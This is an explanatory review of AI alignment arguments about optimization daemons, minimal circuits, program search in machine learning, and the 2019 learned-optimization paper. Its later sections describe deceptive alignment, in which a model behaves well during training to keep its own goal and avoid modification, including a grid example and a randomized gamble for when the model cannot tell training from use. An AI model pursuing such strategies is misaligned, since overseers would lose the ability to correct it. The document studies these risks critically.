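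*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. The universal prior is incomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable universe cannot run it, and neither can anyone they try to influence. This makes it unclear how they could search for universes where people use it. They might reason about it in general terms, as Christiano did, or target people who use an approximation. But an approximate learner can run only approximate versions of the inhabitants, who would have to approximate the learner in turn. It isn't obvious that the original argument still holds under these layers of approximation.

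Even if the argument is right about Solomonoff's method, it depends on a feature that neural networks may lack. It is nearly true by definition that Solomonoff's method samples programs in proportion to a weighting, so it makes sense to ask how much of the weight belongs to manipulators. To apply the conclusion to a trained network, one would first have to show that training also picks programs in proportion to a weighting of this kind.

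### Daemons inside an ideal agent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, asked whether an ideal agent would have this problem in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017), which she presents mostly as a restatement of points Christiano had made. In her example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might design a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots programmed to pursue the aliens' values.

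Taylor turns this into a small mathematical model. A hash function scrambles a string of bits and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A rocket design is a string of bits that works if its hash begins with 100 zeros and is treacherous if the design's first bit has the wrong value. The agent can check any design, but it would need about 2^100 guesses to find one that works. The aliens know two working designs and send the treacherous one. The agent checks the design, finds that it works, and uses it, because the agent cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery.

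The harm depends on the aliens knowing something the agent does not. Taylor finds this odd, since the agent is running the aliens. An ideal agent should be able to learn everything they know, and would then choose the safe design. She allows for an exception when simulating agents with other values is the most efficient way to discover some facts and the ideal agent can't get those facts without trusting the simulated agents.

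About two weeks later, Taylor partly changed her mind. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* she argues that efficient agents will have daemons and will spend some resources controlling them. She pictures an agent as a tree, with a main goal at the top and layers of subagents with subgoals below it. A goal can become corrupted at every level. But a daemon that takes over has the same problem with its own subagents, so any daemon that lasts must have good defences. She compares this to cancer, which can take over a whale but can't gather food like one. Anything that could do so would need defences against cancer too.

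Those defences could take a worrying amount of resources. If every level of a society, from nations down to individuals and their cells, used 10% more resources for security, and these increases multiplied across ten levels, the total would be about 2.6 times as high. Taylor is unsure how realistic this is. One reader doubted the whole account and pointed out that low-level systems in the brain, such as those for vision, never seem to attempt a takeover.

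Demski and Garrabrant (2019) named this family of problems "subsystem alignment" in *Embedded Agency*, a survey that first appeared online in late 2018. The survey covers obstacles to good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment. One obstacle is that such an agent consists of parts, which "can work at cross purposes". An agent that wants to save the world might build a subagent that only wants to make money, and the two would then conflict. It might also create such a subagent by accident, by searching a space rich enough to contain agents. Demski and Garrabrant thus apply Yudkowsky's condition on programmatic generality to search of any kind. Their survey is informal and does not estimate how often such accidents would happen.

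### Charging for computation

Christiano traced the problem with Solomonoff's method to "too much compute". The method penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time, so a program of a few lines can simulate a whole civilization without any added penalty. An obvious remedy is to penalize running time as well.

The speed prior divides a program's usual weight, 2^(−length), by its running time. Doubling a program's running time therefore lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. In *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (July 2018), Abram Demski offers an argument that daemons would not dominate this prior.

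Suppose the answer to a problem is a string of 30 bits. One program stores the answer, which takes 30 bits. Another tries the 2^30 possible strings, about a billion, until it finds the one that works. Leaving aside the bits needed to describe the search, the universal prior gives the searching program 2^30 times as much weight because it doesn't store the answer. Under the speed prior, its billion steps add a 30-bit penalty, which cancels the advantage. A program that stores 10 bits of the answer and searches for the other 20 also has a total penalty of 30 bits.

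Demski assumes that intelligence always works either by brute-force search or by stored knowledge that shortens the search. On that assumption, a daemon that finds the answer by thinking can at best tie with a program that simply contains the answer. He calls the argument "very fake" and admits that even its conclusion, that daemons are at most as likely as the alternative, is rather sad.

One reply gives a good counterexample, a problem that can be solved quickly without brute force or much stored knowledge. The problem is a set of equations with 100 unknowns, each of them 0 or 1, where each equation fixes whether the sum of certain unknowns is odd or even. Trying every combination takes up to 2^100 steps. A short program can instead use the standard method from school algebra, eliminating one unknown at a time, which takes about a million steps. Its running time adds a penalty of about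 20 bits, whereas storing the answer would add 100 bits. Intelligence might include many methods like this. The example removes the reason for thinking that a daemon couldn't win under the speed prior, though it doesn't prove that one would.

### The smallest circuit

Two months before Demski's post, Christiano (2018) had considered an even stricter penalty on computation in *Open question*. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates without loops, so every step of a computation needs its own gate. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his behaviour, could be a daemon.

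He suspects not. If a daemon predicts well because it has reasoned that good predictors survive, some of the gates in its circuit work out whether to predict well. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" makes the circuit smaller and prevents the daemon from deciding otherwise. The smallest circuit should therefore contain no such reasoning.

Turning this into a proof is difficult because there is no exact definition of a daemon, and its parts may be so tangled that nobody can tell which gates to remove. In the extreme case, the circuit's workings might be hidden by cryptography, and then no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller circuit. Christiano also doubted that the question mattered much in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. He gave the example of weight sharing, in which a network uses the same weights in many places. He hoped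 that work on the question would produce ideas for harder problems.

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimization, offered an answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019). He accepts that a deceptive model wastes computation, since it has to keep checking whether training is over. But he argues that if a circuit has to handle many tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever training data it receives, its smallest version might do machine learning internally, searching for a model and then running it. Although the circuit is small, it could search through large models, one of which might be deceptive.

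The proof combines a set of tasks into one large task that starts by choosing one of them at random. Doing well enough on the combined task is the same as doing well enough on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. If that circuit runs a deceptive model on one of the original tasks, it will sometimes do so on the combined task. Hubinger concludes that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive if a suitable set of tasks exists.

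Readers pointed out how much depends on that condition. One noticed that the proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive" nor the assumption about internal search, so it would work for any other property. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and replied that he included the story about search to make the starting assumptions plausible. Another reader asked why the smallest circuit would search at all. People train models because they can't write the right program directly, but that difficulty doesn't apply to the smallest circuit, and the pressure that removes wasteful deception should remove wasteful search too. Hubinger replied that storing answers takes too much circuitry when there are enough tasks. For instance, a circuit that must find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function would probably do better with something like gradient descent than with a huge table.

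Both points are reasonable, and the exchange did not settle which applies to realistic tasks. If Hubinger is right, penalizing computation may keep the outer search safe but leave the searches that a model runs internally unprotected. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of a later argument by Hubinger, grants that deceptive models use more computation but rejects penalizing it, because the resulting models would not perform well enough to compete.

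### How much of this concerned gradient descent?

Most of these arguments describe a learner that compares whole programs or circuits, regardless of where they are in the space, or an agent that chooses which subagents to run. None of them describes how a network changes during training.

| Work | What the search covers | What it penalizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2016) | All programs | Length | An informal argument that manipulators could control some predictions |
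| *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* | Rocket designs, with help from simulated aliens | Nothing | A toy model in which harm requires the aliens to know more than the agent |
| *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* | Ways to divide a goal among subagents | Inefficiency | An informal argument that efficient agents need defences |
| *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* | All programs | Length and running time | Daemons at most tie, on an assumption with clear counterexamples |
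| *Open question* | Boolean circuits | Number of gates | An intuition that the smallest is safe, without a proof |
| *Embedded Agency* | Any space rich enough to contain agents | Nothing in particular | An informal statement of the problem |
| *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* | Boolean circuits | Number of gates | A proof that the smallest can be deceptive, if suitable tasks exist |

Christiano wrote in *Open question* that he didn't know whether daemons were a real problem. He found that uncertainty concerning in itself because he wanted a strong argument for safety, not just a method that seemed to work. Hubinger warned in a footnote that the usual argument about the simplest program "does not straightforwardly generalize to actual machine learning systems".

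Neural networks differ from the programs in Solomonoff's mixture in several ways that make the argument for daemons harder to transfer. A network cannot simulate a universe for billions of years in a single pass, so it cannot contain the manipulators described in the universal prior. Because the amount of computation per pass is fixed, gradient descent also does not reward a faster algorithm inside the network. The speed prior and the smallest circuit therefore penalize computation that standard training holds fixed. A daemon in a network would also have to develop through small changes to the weights, while a program in Solomonoff's mixture is there from the beginning.

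The selection claim carries over best to neural network training, since an agent that predicted well for its own reasons would get the same loss as a network that simply predicted equally well. Demski also thought it plausible that training a massive network in a complex enough setting would produce a general reasoner that plans towards goals, but he gave no argument that gradient descent would find one.

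Other authors gave an account of daemons that does involve the path of training. In *Old post writing on optimization daemons*, a LessWrong reader looks for a post in which a daemon steers a model through parameter space, along narrow paths of low loss between walls of high loss. The reader thought Yudkowsky had written it, but it was John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search*, from 2020. In this account, gradient descent preserves some structure in the weights because any small change to it would raise the loss. Whether such a structure could form depends on the shape of the loss around the network's current weights, which can't be determined by counting the programs in the space.

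## What did machine learning researchers mean by program search?

Machine learning researchers also described learning as a search for programs. Some meant this literally and wrote software that ran one program after another until it found one that fit the data. Others used the phrase for gradient descent, which works quite differently, though they thought it might achieve something similar.

### Levin's universal search

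In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that makes Solomonoff's idea computable by limiting how long each program runs. As Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) explain in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, the search goes in rounds, and in round i a program of length l may run for 2^i × 2^(−l) steps. In round 12, for example, a 10-bit program gets 4 steps and a 2-bit program gets 1,024. A program that never finishes can't block the search, because the next program runs when its time is up. The search can stop at the first program whose output passes a test.

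A 20-bit program that needs about 1,000 steps gets enough time in round 30, when the search may have used billions of steps. Adding one bit to the program's length doubles the search time, as does doubling its running time. The speed prior weighs length against running time in the same way.

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to neural networks in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). His method tries out programs that each print a list of weights. It loads each list into the network and checks whether the network gets the training examples right, rather than adjusting the weights step by step.

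Piepenbrock and Brugman rebuilt two of his experiments. In one, a network with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has to output how many are 1. The network only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so the one setting that always works has all 100 weights equal to 1. The three training examples give three equations in 100 unknowns, so infinitely many settings fit. Gradient descent does badly here because if an input is 0 in all three examples, its weight gets no gradient and stays where it started.

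The program search finds the right setting in its fourth round, with the four-number program 1, 0, 2, 0. The first pair outputs the number stored at address 0, which is the program's own first number, 1. The second pair jumps back to address 0, so the program outputs 1s until the list of weights is full.

The search works because the intended rule happens to be very short in a language with 13 instructions, including "output" and "jump". Even so, Piepenbrock and Brugman limited the programs to 10 cells of working memory, because allowing the original 1,000 made the search too large. Schmidhuber reported that his method could generalize better than earlier neural network algorithms on some toy problems, but acknowledged that large applications were a long way off.

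The sampling claim is nearly true by construction in his experiment, because the search is designed to favour short, fast programs. The experiment also shows why the claim doesn't carry over to gradient descent, which can arrive at different weights given the same network and the same three examples. Schmidhuber himself distinguished the two methods. In *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) he wrote that nobody had yet applied optimal program search to recurrent networks, and he counted gradient descent among the "more or less heuristic search techniques" used instead.

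### Why call the weights a program?

A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back as inputs at the next step, so it can keep computing for as long as necessary. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. Their construction uses 1,058 units to simulate a universal Turing machine.

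The hard part is memory, because a Turing machine has an unlimited tape and the network has a fixed number of units. Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the machine's current position and store each half as a single number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. Adding a 1 to the near end of a half-tape changes its number from q to q/4 + 3/4, and adding a 0 changes it to q/4 + 1/4. Starting from an empty half-tape, adding a 1 gives 0.75, and then adding a 0 gives 0.4375. To read the nearest symbol, the network calculates 4q − 2, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Here the result is −0.25, which becomes 0, the symbol added last. These operations use only multiplication, addition and this cut-off, which are all the units can do.

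The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. Each symbol takes up two binary digits, so a standard 32-bit number would have room for only about 12 symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag also designed the weights instead of training them, and left questions about learning to future work. Their theorem is therefore a very strong version of the expressiveness claim, but it doesn't show which programs training would find. When Yudkowsky described a network he thought was probably safe from daemons, he ruled out recurrence, which this proof relies on.

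Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) likewise calls recurrent neural networks (RNNs) general computers and uses "program" for the behaviour that a network's weights determine. His *One Big Net For Everything* (2018) says, "The weight matrix of an RNN is its program." The Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning*, by contrast, describes RNNs as geometric transformations inside a loop that a human wrote, calls them "extremely limited in what they can represent", and proposes adding programming primitives such as further loops. The theorem doesn't refute this criticism, because it assumes unlimited precision, which real networks lack.

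### Short descriptions of weights

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp linked learning to short descriptions without referring to programs. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, they imagine a sender who knows the training inputs and the right answers, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its error on each example, so the receiver can work out the answers. The best network makes the whole message shortest. Finely tuned weights reduce the errors but take more bits to send.

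If the sender and receiver both expect the weights to follow a bell curve of fixed width around zero, the number of bits needed to send the weights grows with the sum of their squares. The usual penalty on large weights is therefore roughly a penalty on description length. Hinton and van Camp refined it by counting fewer bits for weights that don't need to be exact. When the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight averages 0, their formula gives about half a bit if the weight can vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 6 bits if that standard deviation is only 0.01.

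Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) uses a related argument to design a training method. The method looks for large regions of parameter space where the error stays nearly constant, because weights in such a region don't have to be exact. This is one reason to connect a solution's simplicity with the amount of parameter space it takes up, the quantity Valle Pérez and colleagues focus on.

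A short description of the weights is different from a short program. With the bell-curve code, the sender encodes each of the counting network's 100 weights separately, while Schmidhuber's four-number program prints them all. A preference for "simple" networks could therefore mean several things. These methods also deliberately favor simplicity, so their success doesn't show that plain gradient descent does too.

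### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, popularized the idea of training as program search in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary programming, which he calls Software 1.0, a person writes every line, which picks out one point in program space. In Software 2.0, the person sets a goal for the program's behaviour, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go. The person also chooses the network's layout, or architecture, which limits the search to programs that the network's weights can encode. The computer then searches those programs for one that works.

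Karpathy writes that with neural networks, "we restrict the search to a continuous subset of the program space". Course notes, including Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), repeated the phrase. Continuity matters because gradient descent needs small changes to the program to produce small changes in the loss. Changing a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 usually does this. Ordinary code can't be adjusted by such small amounts, and changing even one character might crash the program or make no difference.

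The search covers only a "subset" of program space, partly because a single pass through a typical network does a fixed amount of computation. Karpathy lists the fixed computation as an advantage, since it rules out infinite loops.

The wording of Karpathy's essay changed over time. A copy posted by ab2005 (2017) in early December already contains the phrase "continuous subset", but in that copy the programmer specifies "constraints" on the program's behaviour rather than a "goal". Karpathy uses both words for what the programmer asks for, whereas alignment writers worry about a goal inside the program that the search returns.

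Karpathy compares the dataset and the architecture to source code, and training to compiling, the step that turns source code into a file a computer can run. Programmers who work this way spend most of their time collecting, cleaning and labelling data. If the network fails on some rare case, they add more examples of it.

This describes the work well, but it makes training sound more predictable than it is. A correct compiler preserves what the source code specifies for every input the program might get. A dataset gives the right answers only for its own examples, so all four surviving rules in the eight-row example would count as correct compilations. Karpathy acknowledges that the results are hard to understand. He expects that in many areas people will have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He also warns that networks can "silently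 fail", for instance by adopting biases in their data.

Vicki Boykis responded soon after the essay appeared. Her *Data ex machina* divides the work into collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features, designing the network, training it and evaluating it. She thinks the computer can take over only design and training, because the rest needs custom code and human judgement. Most of her criticism is about how much work remains for people, but evaluation also matters for alignment, because if nobody can read the program, people have to judge it mainly by its outputs. Boykis asks what happens when a network can't tell a red traffic light from a green one and nobody understands why.

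In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy still describes training as searching program space by gradient descent, but now uses the idea to predict which jobs AI will automate. He argues that Software 2.0 automates what people can verify, whereas Software 1.0 automates what they can specify. A task suits Software 2.0 if the system can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. He uses this to explain why AI has advanced fastest in areas such as mathematics and coding. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that training on verifiable tasks will generalize.

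The post is about jobs, but the selection claim applies to any task scored this way. A developer can automatically check whether a proof is correct, but checking why the model produced it is much harder.

### Sutskever's small circuits

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used program search to explain why deep learning works. In a 2018 lecture at MIT, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, he started from the idea that the shortest program that does very well on some data will also generalize best. He said that finding that program is intractable because a small change to a program can completely change its behaviour.

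Sutskever proposed searching for small circuits instead. A network with 50 layers is like a parallel computer that gets 50 steps to run, and he said that even two hidden layers can sort a list of numbers. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient, makes it possible to find circuits that fit the data. He called this "circuit search" and described its success as the miracle on which the rest of AI stands.

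The theorem is about the shortest program, but ordinary training lowers the error of a circuit whose size the developers have fixed, and doesn't look for the smallest circuit that works. It may not find a circuit that fits the data perfectly either. Schmidhuber's 2014 survey cites proofs that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Sutskever granted that training can fail on artificial datasets but said this doesn't seem to be a problem in practice. That is a fair answer to the worry about fitting the data, but it leaves open whether the circuit that training finds is simple in the sense the theorem requires.

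Sutskever developed the idea in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley on why learning from unlabelled data helps with other tasks. The Decoder covered the talk in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he imagined compressing two files together. If, for example, they take 1,000 and 500 bits separately but 1,300 bits together, the compressor has found 200 bits of shared structure, so patterns in the first file have helped it predict the second.

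The ideal compressor would replace the data with the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Like Solomonoff's method, this compressor is incomputable, but Sutskever suggested that training a 100-layer network with SGD is like searching over programs that run on a computer with limited memory and time. He called the result a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor".

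He presented this as a resemblance and did not prove it. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* describes an objection raised at the talk, that the order of the data doesn't matter for Kolmogorov complexity but does matter when training a network. If the order matters, a list of the programs that fit the data, with their lengths, isn't enough to predict which one training will find.

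### The same idea with different conclusions

The similarities in language are best treated as parallels, since Schmidhuber and the alignment writers both built on Solomonoff and could easily have arrived at them independently. Yudkowsky's article on daemons probably appeared in 2016, before Karpathy's essay could have influenced it. About three months after Sutskever's MIT lecture, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit could be a daemon, but the close dates and shared interest in circuits don't show that he got the idea from the lecture. Karpathy also wrote of searching program space, but that doesn't show that Hubinger and colleagues took their phrase "searching for algorithms" from him.

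The machine learning researchers mostly wanted to explain why machine learning worked. Schmidhuber and Sutskever used short programs to explain how a system could do well on examples it had never seen, and Karpathy used search to explain how people could get programs they could never have written. Alignment writers took much the same idea and asked what else a program found this way might do.

Both groups can be right because they are often talking about different inputs. Sutskever said in a 2023 talk that the mathematical guarantee for learning from labelled examples holds only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A network could do well on such data and still pursue an unwanted goal when its circumstances change. Sutskever also said in the talk that he had moved all his research to alignment, and the person who posted the transcript on LessWrong believed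 that Sutskever's work on unsupervised learning solved the problem of controlling AI.

That hope depends on which programs are short. In Schmidhuber's counting task, the shortest program that fit the three examples was the one people wanted. In Christiano's argument about the universal prior, a short program might contain a civilization that manipulates the predictions. Both results come from favouring short programs. Even if gradient descent also favours them, researchers would still need to know whether the programs that are short by its measure have the intended goals.

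## What did the 2019 paper on learned optimization add?

Hubinger and colleagues moved the discussion of daemons from ideal reasoners to ordinary machine learning. They asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer, and what objective such a network would have. They call their work speculative, and much of it describes conditions that would increase or reduce the danger.

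### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if the system itself searches through options. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because it was the designer who searched for a shape that would hold water. A typical image classifier is like the cap, since training optimized it to label pictures correctly but it doesn't compare options itself. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best would count as an optimizer.

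If gradient descent produced such a network, there would be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and the network the *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Training scores the network on the base objective, and the network uses the mesa-objective to choose among its possible outputs. Programmers write only the base objective. Inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what the programmers want.

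The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues hoped their vocabulary would replace "daemon", a word that came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the mesa-optimizer sound too much like a person.

The paper's simplest example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things would earn the same reward. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to a door, which would make it *robustly aligned*, or to a red object, which would make it only *pseudo-aligned*. The second case is worrying because the agent still navigates well but uses its skill to reach the wrong thing.

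The maze shows that training data can leave more than one goal possible, just as the six training rows left two answers possible in the eight-row example. It doesn't show that the agent plans, because a network that steered towards red by reflex, without comparing routes, would make the same mistake. The paper uses a separate term, "behavioral objective", for the goal a system's behaviour appears to serve. Internal search matters because a system that plans could pursue the wrong goal competently in situations where reflexes would fail.

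### From parameters to algorithms

The paper's introduction first describes training as a search through parameters, then as a search for algorithms, and the rest of the paper usually uses the second description. The glossary defines a base optimizer as something that "searches through algorithms according to some objective". In a later example, the base optimizer is "selecting for programs with low description length", which makes it close to Solomonoff's ideal learner.

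The change of wording matters when an argument depends on one algorithm being more likely than another, but not when the point is only that a network could encode many algorithms or that the loss doesn't measure their goals. Programs have lengths, unlike settings of the weights, so anyone who pictures a search through programs can easily assume that it favours short ones. Of the paper's two main arguments for expecting mesa-optimizers, only the one about compression depends on a preference for short descriptions; the other is about varied environments.

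### A toy model of varied environments

The work of finding good actions can happen during training, which tunes the network's responses in advance, or when the network is running and searches for a good action itself. Hubinger and colleagues measure both kinds of work in bits. One bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

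Suppose the environment contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of them, leaving P − f(x) for tuning. Tuning for one situation is useless in the others, so each situation gets only (P − f(x))/N. The network can apply its whole x bits of search to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

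(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, the total is 1,000/N + x(1 − 10/N). Each extra bit of search adds 1 bit and removes 10/N bits of tuning. When N is below 10, the loss is larger than the gain, so the best x is 0. When N is above 10, the gain is larger, so the best x is 100, which uses all 1,000 bits.

| Number of situations (N) | Total with x = 0 | Total with x = 50 | Total with x = 100 |
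|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

The jump from 0 to 100 comes from choosing a straight line for f(x). In general, dividing the tuning among more situations makes it less useful, while search keeps its value. The paper illustrates this with plants and animals. Evolution can give a plant only fairly simple responses, whereas an animal with a brain can work out what to do in a place none of its ancestors saw.

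The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. In the comments on the forum version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues), one reader pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If one policy served every situation, the tuning would not need to be divided by N. The total would be 1,000 − 10x + x, or 1,000 − 9x, and the best x would be 0 however many situations there were.

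The model also assumes that a good searcher takes the same number of bits to produce in every environment. Another reader objected that many hard search problems become easy when they have a special structure, so a good searcher needs knowledge of its environment, and that knowledge takes bits too. One of the authors agreed that the number of bits varies, but expected the amount of search needed to vary more.

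It is also unclear how to count bits for gradient descent, which never halves a list of options. A commenter suggested finding the share of all weight settings that reach a loss at least as low as the one training reached, then counting how many halvings would produce that share. For the single unit in the eight-row example, one in 16 random weight settings gets all six training rows right, so fitting them takes 4 bits. This measures how hard it would be to reach the result by chance, but it doesn't tell us which of those successful settings training will find.

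Finally, the model assumes that training reaches the best x. Suppose search doesn't work until training has used 600 bits on it, after which each bit of search takes 10 more, as before. Then x can be at most 40, and search does better than tuning alone only when N is above 25. A process that accepts only small improvements might never get that far, because using the first 600 bits on search leaves fewer for tuning and brings no benefit.

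Board games were the main practical example. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a trained network with a search procedure that programmers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn something like it. A reader replied that a big enough collection of rules of thumb might work just as well, and that the networks that played the video games Dota and StarCraft had succeeded without hand-written tree search. An author answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for the board games, plays at about International Master level without its search, which is very good but not superhuman.

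Another reader invented a game in which rules of thumb seem useless. In one version, the player starts with a random string and adds A or B to it ten times. After each addition, a hash function scrambles the string. The player wins if the final result, in binary, begins with 1. A guess wins half the time, while a player who can compute all 1,024 sequences in advance will almost always find one that wins. The game shows that some tasks reward search, but neither it nor the toy model shows how many useful tasks resemble this one.

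### Replacing a long list with a short search

The compression argument can work even if the environment never varies. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to output the route through one long maze. The network could store every turn or a general method for solving mazes. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it may produce the general method, making the network a mesa-optimizer that can solve any maze after training on only one.

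Suppose the route has 1,000 turns, each left or right, so storing it takes 1,000 bits. If the search method takes 300 bits, the universal prior would give it 2^700 times as much weight as the stored list, because it is 700 bits shorter. For a maze with only 200 turns, the stored list would be the shorter program. Compression also needs a pattern, and the paper notes that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit.

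This is a good argument about a learner that is biased toward short programs. Applying it to neural networks requires evidence that gradient descent is biased toward short procedures, which is different from a bias toward small weights or simple functions. A short procedure also need not be a search. For example, a person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. A program that does this could be even shorter than one that searches for a route, but it would compare no routes and contain no objective.

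*Risks from Learned Optimization* points out that brains may have been under more pressure to be compact than neural networks are. Gradient descent sets every weight in a network directly, but evolution shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA, so a limited amount of genetic information has to produce a very detailed structure.

### Why the two objectives might differ

Hubinger and colleagues express the selection claim in two equations:

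θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, π is a policy, E is an expected value, and "argmax" means the choice that makes the value largest. In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the base-objective score only through the policy it leads to. Both lines are idealized because they assume that the network plans perfectly and that training finds the best weights regardless of the path it takes.

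In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards light. The delay before each reward in the training data shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training scores only the network's outputs. A network whose objective is light and one whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they will get the same score.

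"Risks from Learned Optimization" then argues that many more objectives fit the training data by coincidence than fit it robustly, and that most mesa-optimizers that score well will therefore be pseudo-aligned. This may be true of the set of possible mesa-optimizers. But predicting what training will produce also requires the claim that training samples from that set and a way to weight the possibilities, and the paper gives no weighting.

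*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives other reasons to expect proxies, objectives only correlated with the base objective in training. One is that proxies save computation. If a child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain gives the child a reason to avoid the injury without that calculation.

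The order in which a network develops its abilities is another reason to expect proxy goals. To pursue a proxy, a network must represent how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it must also represent how the proxy affects the base objective, which is useless without the first representation. Training that improves the network in small steps should therefore tend to produce proxy goals first. This argument is informal and concerns the order in which goals appear, not the final result. But it relies on the path of training, so it would still hold if the sampling claim turned out to be false.

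### Deceptive alignment

With enough varied training, a proxy might stop being good enough, and the network would need to represent the base objective somewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Training could change the network's own objective to match the base objective, or the network could learn the base objective as a fact about the world while keeping a different objective. In the second case, the network might behave well in training only to avoid being changed. They call this *deceptive alignment*, and later writers often call such a network a schemer.

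"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that moves on a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The agent gets five runs, and only the first two are for training. If it goes to B during training, the next update changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three.

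Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent must care about what happens after future updates, have some idea of what training scores, and expect the threat of modification to end. The paper's example assumes all three. *Risks from Learned Optimization* separates whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and says it isn't clear when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates.

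Hiding the difference between training and use would not remove the problem entirely. If the agent in the grid can't tell which run it is in, it can gamble. Going to B with a probability of 5/9 in each run gives an average of 1.13 visits, compared with 1 if it always goes there. (The paper gives the best probability as about 0.61, which does almost as well on these payoffs.)

Whether a real network would end up deceptive depends on several opposing effects. Deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely. But a deceptive network might have a shorter description, because it can look up details of the base objective in its surroundings instead of storing them. And if the network learns what it is being scored on before gradient descent has corrected its objective, it can start to behave perfectly, and training then does little to change the objective further.

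"Risks from Learned Optimization" also claims that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment, because most objectives that fit the training data are pseudo-aligned. Like the earlier argument, this predicts which objective training will produce by counting the possible ones. The discussion of speed is more useful here because it depends on what happens at each update, but it includes no measurements and gives no probability for the outcome.

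### The limits the authors set

"Risks from Learned Optimization" limits the program-space picture most clearly when it discusses realistic training methods. It says it is fairly plausible that the shortest program for a task would be an optimizer, but that with realistic methods it is "less clear to what extent mesa-optimizers will be selected for".

One reason is *reachability*, which the toy model leaves out. Gradient descent makes local changes, so it can reach a mesa-optimizer only by a path along which performance improves at almost every step. This could be a serious obstacle, because a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all.

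Another is *model capacity*, meaning the range of algorithms the network can encode. They first called this "algorithmic range", but one of them explained in the comments to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that they changed the term to avoid confusing machine learning researchers. The old term was arguably better because, as a reader noted, a lookup table can have a huge capacity for storing answers but run only one kind of procedure.

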